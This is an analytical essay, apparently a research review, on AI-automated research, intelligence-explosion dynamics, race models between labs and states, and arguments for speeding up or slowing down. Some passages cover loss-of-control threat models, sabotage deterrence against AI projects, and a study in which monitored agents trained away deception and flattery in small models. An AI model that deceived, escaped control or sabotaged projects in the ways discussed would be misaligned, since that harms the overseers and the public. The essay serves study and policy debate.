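The speedup depends on how well additional researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is high, many researchers with few chips can still make progress by thinking harder about each experiment, but if it is low, they end up waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that an explosion driven by software alone looks possible if σ is above 1 and the returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps total research effort, no matter how many AI researchers the lab adds. An explosion would then require improvements to get so much easier as the software gets better that even a constant staff of human researchers could set one off. Decades of evidence that ideas get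 harder to find make this unlikely.

A simple example shows how much σ matters. Suppose labour (L) and computing power (C) carry equal weight, each starts at 1, and research effort is

(½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

With C held at 1, research effort increases as follows. The σ = 1 row uses the formula's limiting value, the square root of L.

| σ | Ten times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
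|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No ceiling |

If σ is 0.5, almost all the benefit of adding labour comes from the first tenfold increase, and 20 million AI researchers would achieve little more than 20,000 would.

According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms alone would not solve this. They would let a lab run more experiments of a given size, but they would also make its largest training runs more powerful, so the experiments would have to grow to match.

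Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow like this. Small tests may be a poor guide to what works in the biggest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to much larger ones, and large numbers of automated researchers might learn to do so more reliably. I expect the answer to depend on the kind of research, since finding a bug in training code rarely takes a giant experiment, while testing a new model design at full scale does.

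Data could also limit progress. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models increasingly learn from their own attempts, because a computer can quickly check whether an attempt worked. AI research has some of this advantage, since an agent can change a training method and measure the result. In biology, a model may have to wait for a laboratory experiment. An explosion could therefore bring large advances in programming and AI research while other fields advanced more slowly.

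### Hard tasks and slow training runs

The equation for A assumes full automation, but a lab could automate nearly everything and still have to wait for people to do the rest. If people must do a tenth of the work, at their present speed and in sequence with the rest, research can go at most ten times faster. How far the loop gets before full automation therefore depends on how quickly the last human tasks disappear.

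*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two ways that better software adds to a lab's research capacity. It makes the lab's computing power go further, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the long run, the weaker of these two effects determines how fast capacity grows. If a 1% improvement in software raises research capacity by m%, progress accelerates when λ × m is greater than β. Chan and colleagues' simpler equation sets m at 1. With their values of λ and β, m has to be at least 0.72 for progress to accelerate. If the share of human-only tasks shrank so slowly that m was 0.5, progress would slow down even though r, on the simpler definition, was 1.39.

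A model by Davidson and colleagues, which Chan and colleagues cite, allows for faster progress. It covers both hardware and software, and in it, automating both fast enough could produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Neither result is a forecast, because there are no good data on which research tasks will resist automation or how much they will slow the others.

Training runs set a more concrete limit, since the largest can take three months or more. At the end of the 17-month scenario, software quality would be doubling about every 12 days. A lab could not keep up that pace if every improvement required training a new model from scratch. It would have to keep improving an existing model or find ways to train much faster. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how far either approach can go.

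Toby Ord's *The dynamics of intelligence explosions* (2026) gives a theoretical treatment of the time between rounds of research. Adding a fixed minimum length for each round to the equation rules out infinite progress in a finite time, because only so many rounds fit into a year. Progress can still accelerate, because each generation can improve on its predecessor by more than the last one did. From outside, this would look like a series of growing jumps. These could be harder to manage than a smooth rise, because a lab would see little change for three months and then have a much more capable system all at once.

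### How much has progress already accelerated?

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best available measurement. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to extracts quoted by thezvi. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

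The estimate depends on how METR calculates it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative methods, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Infobae adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster than it was. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, so messier research skills may have improved less.

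METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. Progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of that 0.9 increase gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast "with help from AI". Readers could easily misread this as crediting AI with the whole increase.

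Anthropic's own figures look lower at first. Its public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate just below twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. In September, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi, and the documentation for the smaller Haiku 5.5 later gave 1.7.

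The figures cover at least three different quantities, which explains some of the apparent disagreement.

| What the figure describes | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index compared with its earlier rate, in the Haiku 5.5 documentation | 1.7 times |
| The same comparison by METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| The part of METR's figure due to AI, if AI caused 80% of the increase | About 1.7 times |
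| How much AI speeds up research, in Anthropic's private August report | Just below 2 times |
| Output per researcher, inferred by Kwa from the volume of code | More than 2 times |
| Productivity as staff themselves estimated it | About 12 times |

The Haiku documentation and METR measured the same thing, and METR's figure is higher because it had scores from newer models. Anthropic's August statement was about AI's contribution, while METR's headline figure covers acceleration from any cause. The two organisations' estimates are close once you account for METR's guess about causes. They disagree mainly about whether a number this close to two should count as two. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and Brinsa writes that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

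The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety commitments refer to the pace of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra of METR goes further and thinks the company has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that the exact speed-up was hard to determine (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

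Individual output is a poor measure of the pace of progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) estimates from this increase that each researcher's effective output at least doubled, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. He stresses that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

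Controlled experiments, which would normally settle questions like this, have become harder to run. METR (2026) recruited 57 software developers to study AI's effect on their speed and found severe selection effects. The developers and tasks that AI helps most may be missing from the experiment, so the measured speed-up could be much too low. The developers' own estimates can also be unreliable.

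### Does the loop already sustain itself?

A doubling of the pace does not show that acceleration has become self-sustaining, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing during the period METR studied and people still directed most of the research. *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, sets a stricter test, which Chan and colleagues quote. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI systems can keep speeding up progress on their own, without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. A lab that met this test could freeze its hiring and stop buying chips, and its progress would still get faster.

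Chan and colleagues, citing Cunningham and colleagues, conclude that AI's productivity gains have not yet reached this threshold, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Passing the threshold is necessary for a software-driven explosion but not sufficient, because the acceleration might soon fade or stay too small to compress years of progress into months.

METR's figure can't show how close Anthropic is, partly because the same doubling fits two very different situations. If the staff are right that each of them is 12 times as productive, research effort rises by only 1.8 times in the example above with σ at 0.5, which is close to the observed acceleration. Computing power would then be the main constraint, and further automation would add almost nothing. If the staff greatly overestimate the benefit and are only about twice as productive, extra labour would be turning into progress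 almost one for one, and a much larger automated workforce could bring a much larger acceleration.

The second explanation seems more likely, because METR tentatively found no major bottleneck and informal staff polls are weak evidence. But METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Data on how labs divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers would help show which explanation is right. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this data.

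A rough calculation suggests that AI working on its own accounts for only part of the present acceleration. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August. If it had done that share instantly and given no help with the rest, research would have gone 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. For AI to contribute a 1.7-fold speedup, it would also have to help substantially with the work that people still lead. In METR's interviews, staff attributed the acceleration mainly to assistance. If so, much of the effect of full automation is still to come.

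### What the speed means for a lead

If Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier pace, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the earlier pace. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, the same lead equals about four to nine months.

At ten times today's pace, a three-month lead equals 30 months of current progress, but only if the pace has been that high for the whole three months. In the 17-month scenario, the pace is still rising, so when the leader completes the ninth doubling, a follower three months behind would trail by about a year and a half of current progress. If r were 0.8 and automation brought no initial jump, a three-month lead at the same stage would equal less than one month of current progress. Labs that disagree about r can therefore disagree about whether a three-month lead is worth fighting for.

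If research moves at ten times today's pace, a lab that pauses alone for three months to work on safety gives up 30 months of progress at today's pace. A safety problem that takes people three months to solve will still take three months unless AI also speeds up that work. A lab that expects such acceleration therefore has more reason to do its safety work beforehand, when each month of delay means giving up much less progress.

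## Why does an early expected date push labs to race?

Even early safety work slows a lab somewhat, and a close rival may not stop to do the same. The best-known model of this pressure, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can get there sooner by neglecting safety. The model doesn't include arrival dates, so it can't directly show how an expected date affects a race, but it does show which conditions a date would have to change to make a race more dangerous.

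### Racing to the precipice

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of

score = c − s

builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions matter.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ determines how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, the most capable team usually wins even if the others drop all their precautions, but if µ is small, cutting precautions can decide the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021),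 which builds on the model, treats capability as the speed at which a firm could develop the technology if it took no precautions, so safety works like staff or time diverted from development.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its own safety level alone. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.9 for team A and 0.6 for team B, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses safety level s, B can win only by choosing a level below s − 0.3. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so B's expected payoff from competing is at best just under s − 0.3. If B lets A win, B gets half the value of a success, for an expected payoff of 0.5s. B gains nothing by competing as long as s − 0.3 is no more than 0.5s, so A can set its safety level as high as 0.6 and still win, with a 40% chance of disaster at that level.

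In general, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader is less careful when a rival is close behind. If A's lead were 0.1 instead of 0.3, its safety would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 80%.

If teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that cuts safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability, c, the safety level is c/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. Both safety levels again have a maximum of 1.

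The table applies the model's formulas with µ = 1 and gives the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These percentages illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of real risk, because nobody knows the true value of µ. Every figure falls if skill counts for more, which means a higher µ. For two teams with enmity of 1, doubling µ to 2 cuts the top row to 0%, 33% and 42%.

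In the model, more enmity always raises the risk. More teams usually raise it too, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safest when no team knows anything about capabilities, because every team then chooses the same moderate level of safety. Once the teams know how their capabilities rank, a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions sharply. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, though they also point out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other.

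People in an experimental race behaved partly as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. Their general appetite for risk mattered less. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, so they need confirmation. The participants also didn't know how long the race would last, so the experiment cannot show whether a nearby finish makes people more reckless.

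### Where the date comes in

Some later models include the length of the race. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a team has to complete W rounds of development to win, and safe development is slower and costs more. In a follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams also earn income from their products in every round, but a team caught ignoring safety earns none.

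In such a setup, a near date weakens the pressure customers can put on labs to make safe products. Suppose the final prize is worth as much as 100 rounds of ordinary income. In a race of 10 rounds, the prize is worth ten times all the ordinary income combined, so the threat of losing some sales over unsafe products hardly deters anyone. In a race of 400 rounds, the prize is worth only a quarter of that income, and a reputation for unsafe products becomes expensive.

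A date can also enter the 2013 model, but only through assumptions about what changes when time is short.

| Assumption about a near date | Effect on the model | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Today's ranking will probably last until the finish | Labs know roughly who is ahead | Higher |
| Trust takes years to build | Enmity stays high | Higher |
| Safety work takes a fixed number of months, however long the race | Risk-taking counts for more compared with skill (lower µ) | Higher |
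| Computing power takes years to build | Fewer teams can compete | Usually lower |

The third assumption explains why a small lead looks so valuable when automation is close. Suppose the leader needs another 12 months to automate its research and a follower needs 15, including three months of safety work. To catch up, the follower has to work 25% faster, which is hard to achieve through better research in a single year. It could also catch up by skipping the safety work. If the leader needs ten years, a follower three months behind has to work only 2.5% faster and has plenty of time to hire people or find a better method. Faster progress after automation would make being first matter even more.

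Unequal access to computing power is the strongest reason to expect few entrants in a short race. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, after the United States tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent capacity to Chinese companies. Huawei's next accelerator can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. A company that far behind in chips is unlikely to catch up by 2028, but it might by 2045.

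A distant date would also give more developers time to become serious competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With more developers, the outcome is more likely to depend on the least cautious one. This is the "unilateralist's curse", and it applies even if all the developers mean well, because they will disagree about what is safe.

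In the model, an early date can be more or less dangerous overall than a distant one. With µ = 1, two labs that know each other's capabilities and have enmity of 1 face a 67% risk. If a distant date means that five labs compete without knowing who is ahead, the risk is 80%. If the extra years also halve enmity, it falls to 60%. So the extra time reduces the risk only if the labs use it to build trust, or if few new competitors appear. The effect on a single lab is clearer, because a lab that expects the finish soon can do little about its rivals' goals or its own skill but can still cut its precautions.

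### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Rivalry between countries adds another reason to hurry. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) examines the argument that the United States must build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task, before China does. The argument assumes that the first country to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. The paper argues that anyone who accepts these premises should conclude that the race is too dangerous to run, though it does not defend the premises themselves.

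If China's leaders believe that an American AI system would leave them defenceless, they have reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps with a limited cyberattack or conventional strike. The United States could avoid this only if China failed to understand the threat, failed to notice the project, or expected to win. If China did not understand the threat, it would not be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race either. The project's enormous data centres and energy use would be very hard to hide. And if China expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety. Chinese spies could also erase the American lead by stealing the research, and China would be more tempted to attack if they failed.

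A country that avoided war could still lose control of its AI system. A decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and rapid progress leaves little time to develop methods of control. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and they could use it to end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

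Because racing is so dangerous, Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their numerical example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints the last two numbers in an unusual order, but only this reading fits their description.)

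In the example, let p be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Inspections could then miss a lot and still provide enough trust. But the threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above 50%. If racing alone were worth more than mutual restraint, no amount of trust would make holding back better.

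The main objection is that governments may not see the payoffs this way. *The Manhattan Trap* gives another example, which shows how a rational government could still choose to race. The United States puts the risk of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10%. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds the system, and would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese system below 10%. The example leaves out war and the concentration of power. If these added more than ten percentage points to the risk of building, holding back would be better. Much of the disagreement about racing depends on how likely people think these disasters are, and officials who are confident in their own engineers and air defences will find the case against racing unpersuasive.

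Companies have even weaker reasons than governments to hold back. A lab that slows down alone loses customers and investors immediately, while most of the harm from a war or an uncontrolled system would fall on other people. Labs could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma even if their governments are in a trust dilemma.

Verification is another weak point. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because military and civilian uses look alike. They expect a superintelligence project to stand out because of its huge, specialised data centres. But labs now automate research with the same kinds of models and chips that they use to serve customers, so inspectors would need to know what the computers are doing as well as where they are. An early date makes verification harder, because governments would have only a year or two to agree on inspections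 and put them in place. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, but they would still need time to negotiate one.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that countries would keep such an agreement voluntarily. Armed forces want the dangerous capabilities that a moratorium would ban, and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. The three instead expect the threat of sabotage to restrain the race, a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would face disaster whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they would sabotage the project.

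Sabotage could escalate in steps. A rival would begin by spying on a lab's messages and devices. It might then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, and later openly attack cooling systems and power plants. The last steps are missile strikes on data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a lab could not protect itself. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

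*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the leading powers are already in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each deters the others from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects, but that this state needs maintenance to stay stable. The paper recommends that each side know which actions would provoke which response. It also recommends that countries build large data centres far from cities, leave them unfortified, and allow inspections, so that a rival doesn't attack a facility that only runs consumer services.

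The most serious difficulty is that a rival has to recognise the dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish today's AI-assisted research from fully autonomous AI research, which they consider very likely to end in a loss of control if a developer pursues it at full speed. Labs are moving gradually from the first to the second. Claude took over a growing share of Anthropic's AI R&D during ordinary commercial work. There was no new building for a satellite to photograph, and a foreign government would have struggled to say when it should have acted.

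If AI research ran at ten times today's pace, three-month-old intelligence about a rival's project would be badly out of date. A government that expected this would have to act early, on weaker evidence, and might attack a project that posed no threat. An early date therefore makes deterrence less stable, because it leaves rivals less time to agree on limits and encourages them to strike before they lose the chance.

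*Racing to the precipice* concludes that a large lead is good for safety because the leader can take precautions and still win. But if rivals can sabotage the leader, a large lead may also provoke them to do it. Anyone who argues that a careful lab should lead therefore has to explain why rivals would tolerate its lead.

### How large are the leads?

The leading American labs are close together. In Epoch AI's capability index, with data up to May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The gap between the highest and lowest of these scores equals less than four months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year, and is much smaller than the uncertainty in each score, which spans at least about 11 points. The lead can also change quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's best score on 19 February,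 and GPT-5.4 Pro passed Gemini's two weeks later.

China is further behind, though estimates of the gap vary. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Inc. Russia reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, estimated six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

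Bloomberg Intelligence, by contrast, reported in October that the gap had shrunk from 15% to a record low of 3% in less than a year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The 3% comes from LiveBench, a test of reasoning and analysis, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Such percentages can't be converted into time, because the last few points on a test may take much longer to gain than the earlier ones. They also vary greatly between tests. In late November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 28%. Estimates in months are more useful here, and most fall between six and nine. Tom's Hardware reports that the lag may grow to nine months as chips become scarcer and American labs get better at preventing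 distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's outputs.

Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, follow closely behind the closed models that companies keep on their own servers. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. But if scores rise 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. The two figures probably differ partly because scores rise in jumps. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April. A closed model had scored higher five months earlier, but the best closed model in April was nearly 8 points ahead.

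Government tests of hacking ability show a similar gap. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the best open model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind the strongest closed ones. Earlier tests found a gap of six to ten months. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. So if a closed lab built a dangerous capability, others might be able to download a model with a similar one within a year, unless progress had accelerated by then.

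At today's pace, the gaps between leading AI companies are too small for one to win the race outright. Several companies are within a few months of one another, and one company's lead can disappear when another releases its next model. The leader may be further ahead than public scores show, since labs keep their newest models private for a time, but a hidden lead would have to be far larger than any visible one to be decisive.

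If automation sharply speeds up research and followers can't copy or steal the results, a lead of a few months could be enough for one lab to win outright. A lab that gives up precautions to win this way is therefore betting on rapid acceleration, which would also leave it the least time to correct a mistake.

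## When is going faster defended as the safer choice?

People who want a careful lab to move quickly usually accept that racing is dangerous but think slowing down could be worse. It might let a reckless company or an authoritarian state take the lead, lead to a sudden jump in capability later, or delay cures and useful safety research. The strength of these arguments depends on when automated AI research arrives, and some of them become arguments for slowing down once it is close.

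### Leading the field in order to improve it

Anthropic warns that systems like its own could cause a catastrophe, but its chief executive defends building them with an argument he calls the "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) starts from the premise that many organisations can build powerful AI, so the risk depends on how carefully they train their systems, which safeguards they add and whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. A company that makes its rivals more careful therefore reduces the risk from their systems as well as its own.

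Amodei describes several ways Anthropic can influence the rest of the industry. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the whole industry. Hiring also puts pressure on rivals. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it.

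A lab can do all of this better when it is ahead, and its lead also gives it time to spend on safety. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. But he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

Suppose a careful lab and its rival would both automate their research in 24 months. The careful lab pushes harder and gets there in 18 months, and the rival responds by getting there in 20. The careful lab can now spend two months using its new system for safety work before the rival catches up, but the rival's system arrives four months earlier than it would have. Pushing harder is the safer choice only if those two months are worth more than the four months of lost preparation, or if the careful lab's example greatly improves the rival's behaviour.

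In a reply from December 2026, thezvi argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into both a race for safety and a race for superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate, so spreading them does little to make up for a faster race to superintelligence. He also points to Amodei's concession that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. So a lab could keep much of its influence from second place without pushing the frontier forward.

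That last point is hard to answer because the case for speed depends on the extra influence a lab gains by being first instead of second, and Amodei doesn't estimate how large it is. He also denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and he now wants the whole industry to slow down.

A near arrival date strengthens the case for going faster to build a lead, but weakens the case for doing so to influence rivals. If automated research is 18 months away, today's leaders will probably still be ahead when it arrives, so they could use their lead when it matters most. But they have little time to change their rivals' habits. If it arrives in 2045, they have many years to influence rivals, but a few months' lead gained in 2026 will have disappeared long before then. A lab that expects the later date therefore has a reason to stay near the frontier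 but very little reason to advance it.

### Avoiding a jump from accumulated computing power

A compute overhang is a stock of computing power much larger than developers have so far used to advance AI. If factories keep making chips while AI development is paused, developers can use many more chips when work resumes. Capability would then jump instead of rising gradually, and safeguards designed for the old systems might fail.

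OpenAI used this idea in 2023 to argue for building AGI soon. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman wrote that short timelines would probably make it easier for labs to coordinate. He also expected short timelines to lead to a slower takeoff (slower progress from the first AGI to much more powerful systems) "due to less of a compute overhang". Lovely quotes the passage in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* and finds the claim about coordination far from obvious.

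*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning, although its two authors don't fully accept it. The argument has four premises:

1. A gradual takeoff is safer than a sudden one, because governments have time to respond and researchers can use each generation of AI to help align the next.
2. An early takeoff is more likely to be gradual. When the post appeared, there were only a handful of leading labs, all of them Western and most of them openly concerned about safety, and less spare computing power had built up.
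3. A month during the takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then study very powerful systems directly.
4. It is possible to get through an early, gradual takeoff safely.

The post concedes that a late and gradual takeoff would be better still, if anyone could arrange one.

Much depends on the third premise. A commenter under the post guesses that hardware and algorithms contribute about equally to progress. If so, a six-month pause that leaves chip production running would add six months with today's systems and remove three months with more advanced ones. The pause would then be harmful overall if a later month is worth more than two present months. Another commenter thinks a month during takeoff is worth ten earlier ones, at least for alignment research. Neither commenter gives data to support these estimates. The second also expects chip production to be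 easier to restrain than software, because chips depend on a fragile international supply chain. A pause that also covered chips would create little overhang.

The best objection to going faster is that a lab can't choose a slow takeoff. It can automate AI research sooner, but how fast AI improves afterwards depends mostly on the technology. If better software alone set off a sharp acceleration, a lab that had hurried to avoid an overhang would have lost years of preparation and still faced a sudden takeoff.

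One commenter on the same post defends acceleration anyway, using invented odds of human survival. If takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, acceleration lowers the odds from 1% to 0%. If overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, it raises them from 5% to 50%. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall odds are 25% with acceleration and 3% without it. This result comes almost entirely from the guess that speed improves the odds tenfold in the second case.

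Lovely argues that Altman's ambition to expand the supply of AI chips doesn't fit the 2023 reasoning, since more chips could mean a larger overhang. OpenAI could answer that chips in constant use are not an overhang. This answer is weaker for automated research, because chips that now serve customers could later run AI researchers instead. The estimate that OpenAI's computing power could support 20 million automated researchers assumes this switch. Building more data centres can therefore create an overhang of research labour even if every chip is in use.

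The plan also requires labs to slow down when the dangerous period begins. Scott Alexander's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI's essay to an imagined ExxonMobil statement promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in 2026, so its promise wasn't empty. But the reconstructed argument works only if the slowdown lasts until labs either solve alignment or agree on a longer one.

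In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts something close to the third premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying the alignment of weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that extra time is valuable now because researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

A nearer date therefore weakens the overhang argument. If automated research is coming in 2028, the months that the argument treats as valuable have probably begun, and a lab that rushes through them contradicts its own reasoning. The argument is stronger if automated research is coming in 2045, because present months are worth less and an overhang has longer to build up.

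### Letting AI do the safety research

OpenAI wants an automated researcher soon because it could also work on alignment. The argument assumes that safety research is short of people, that AI systems can take over much of it, and that getting such systems sooner would leave the world safer. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give evidence for the first assumption in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where they report having far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them.

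The second assumption now has some experimental support. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

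Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitoring system approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agent used the score to decide what to try next. The agents could not train on test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities.

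The score on each test was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

Each agent tried to raise the geometric mean of this number over three to five tests. A geometric mean is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. For example, a method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%.

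According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

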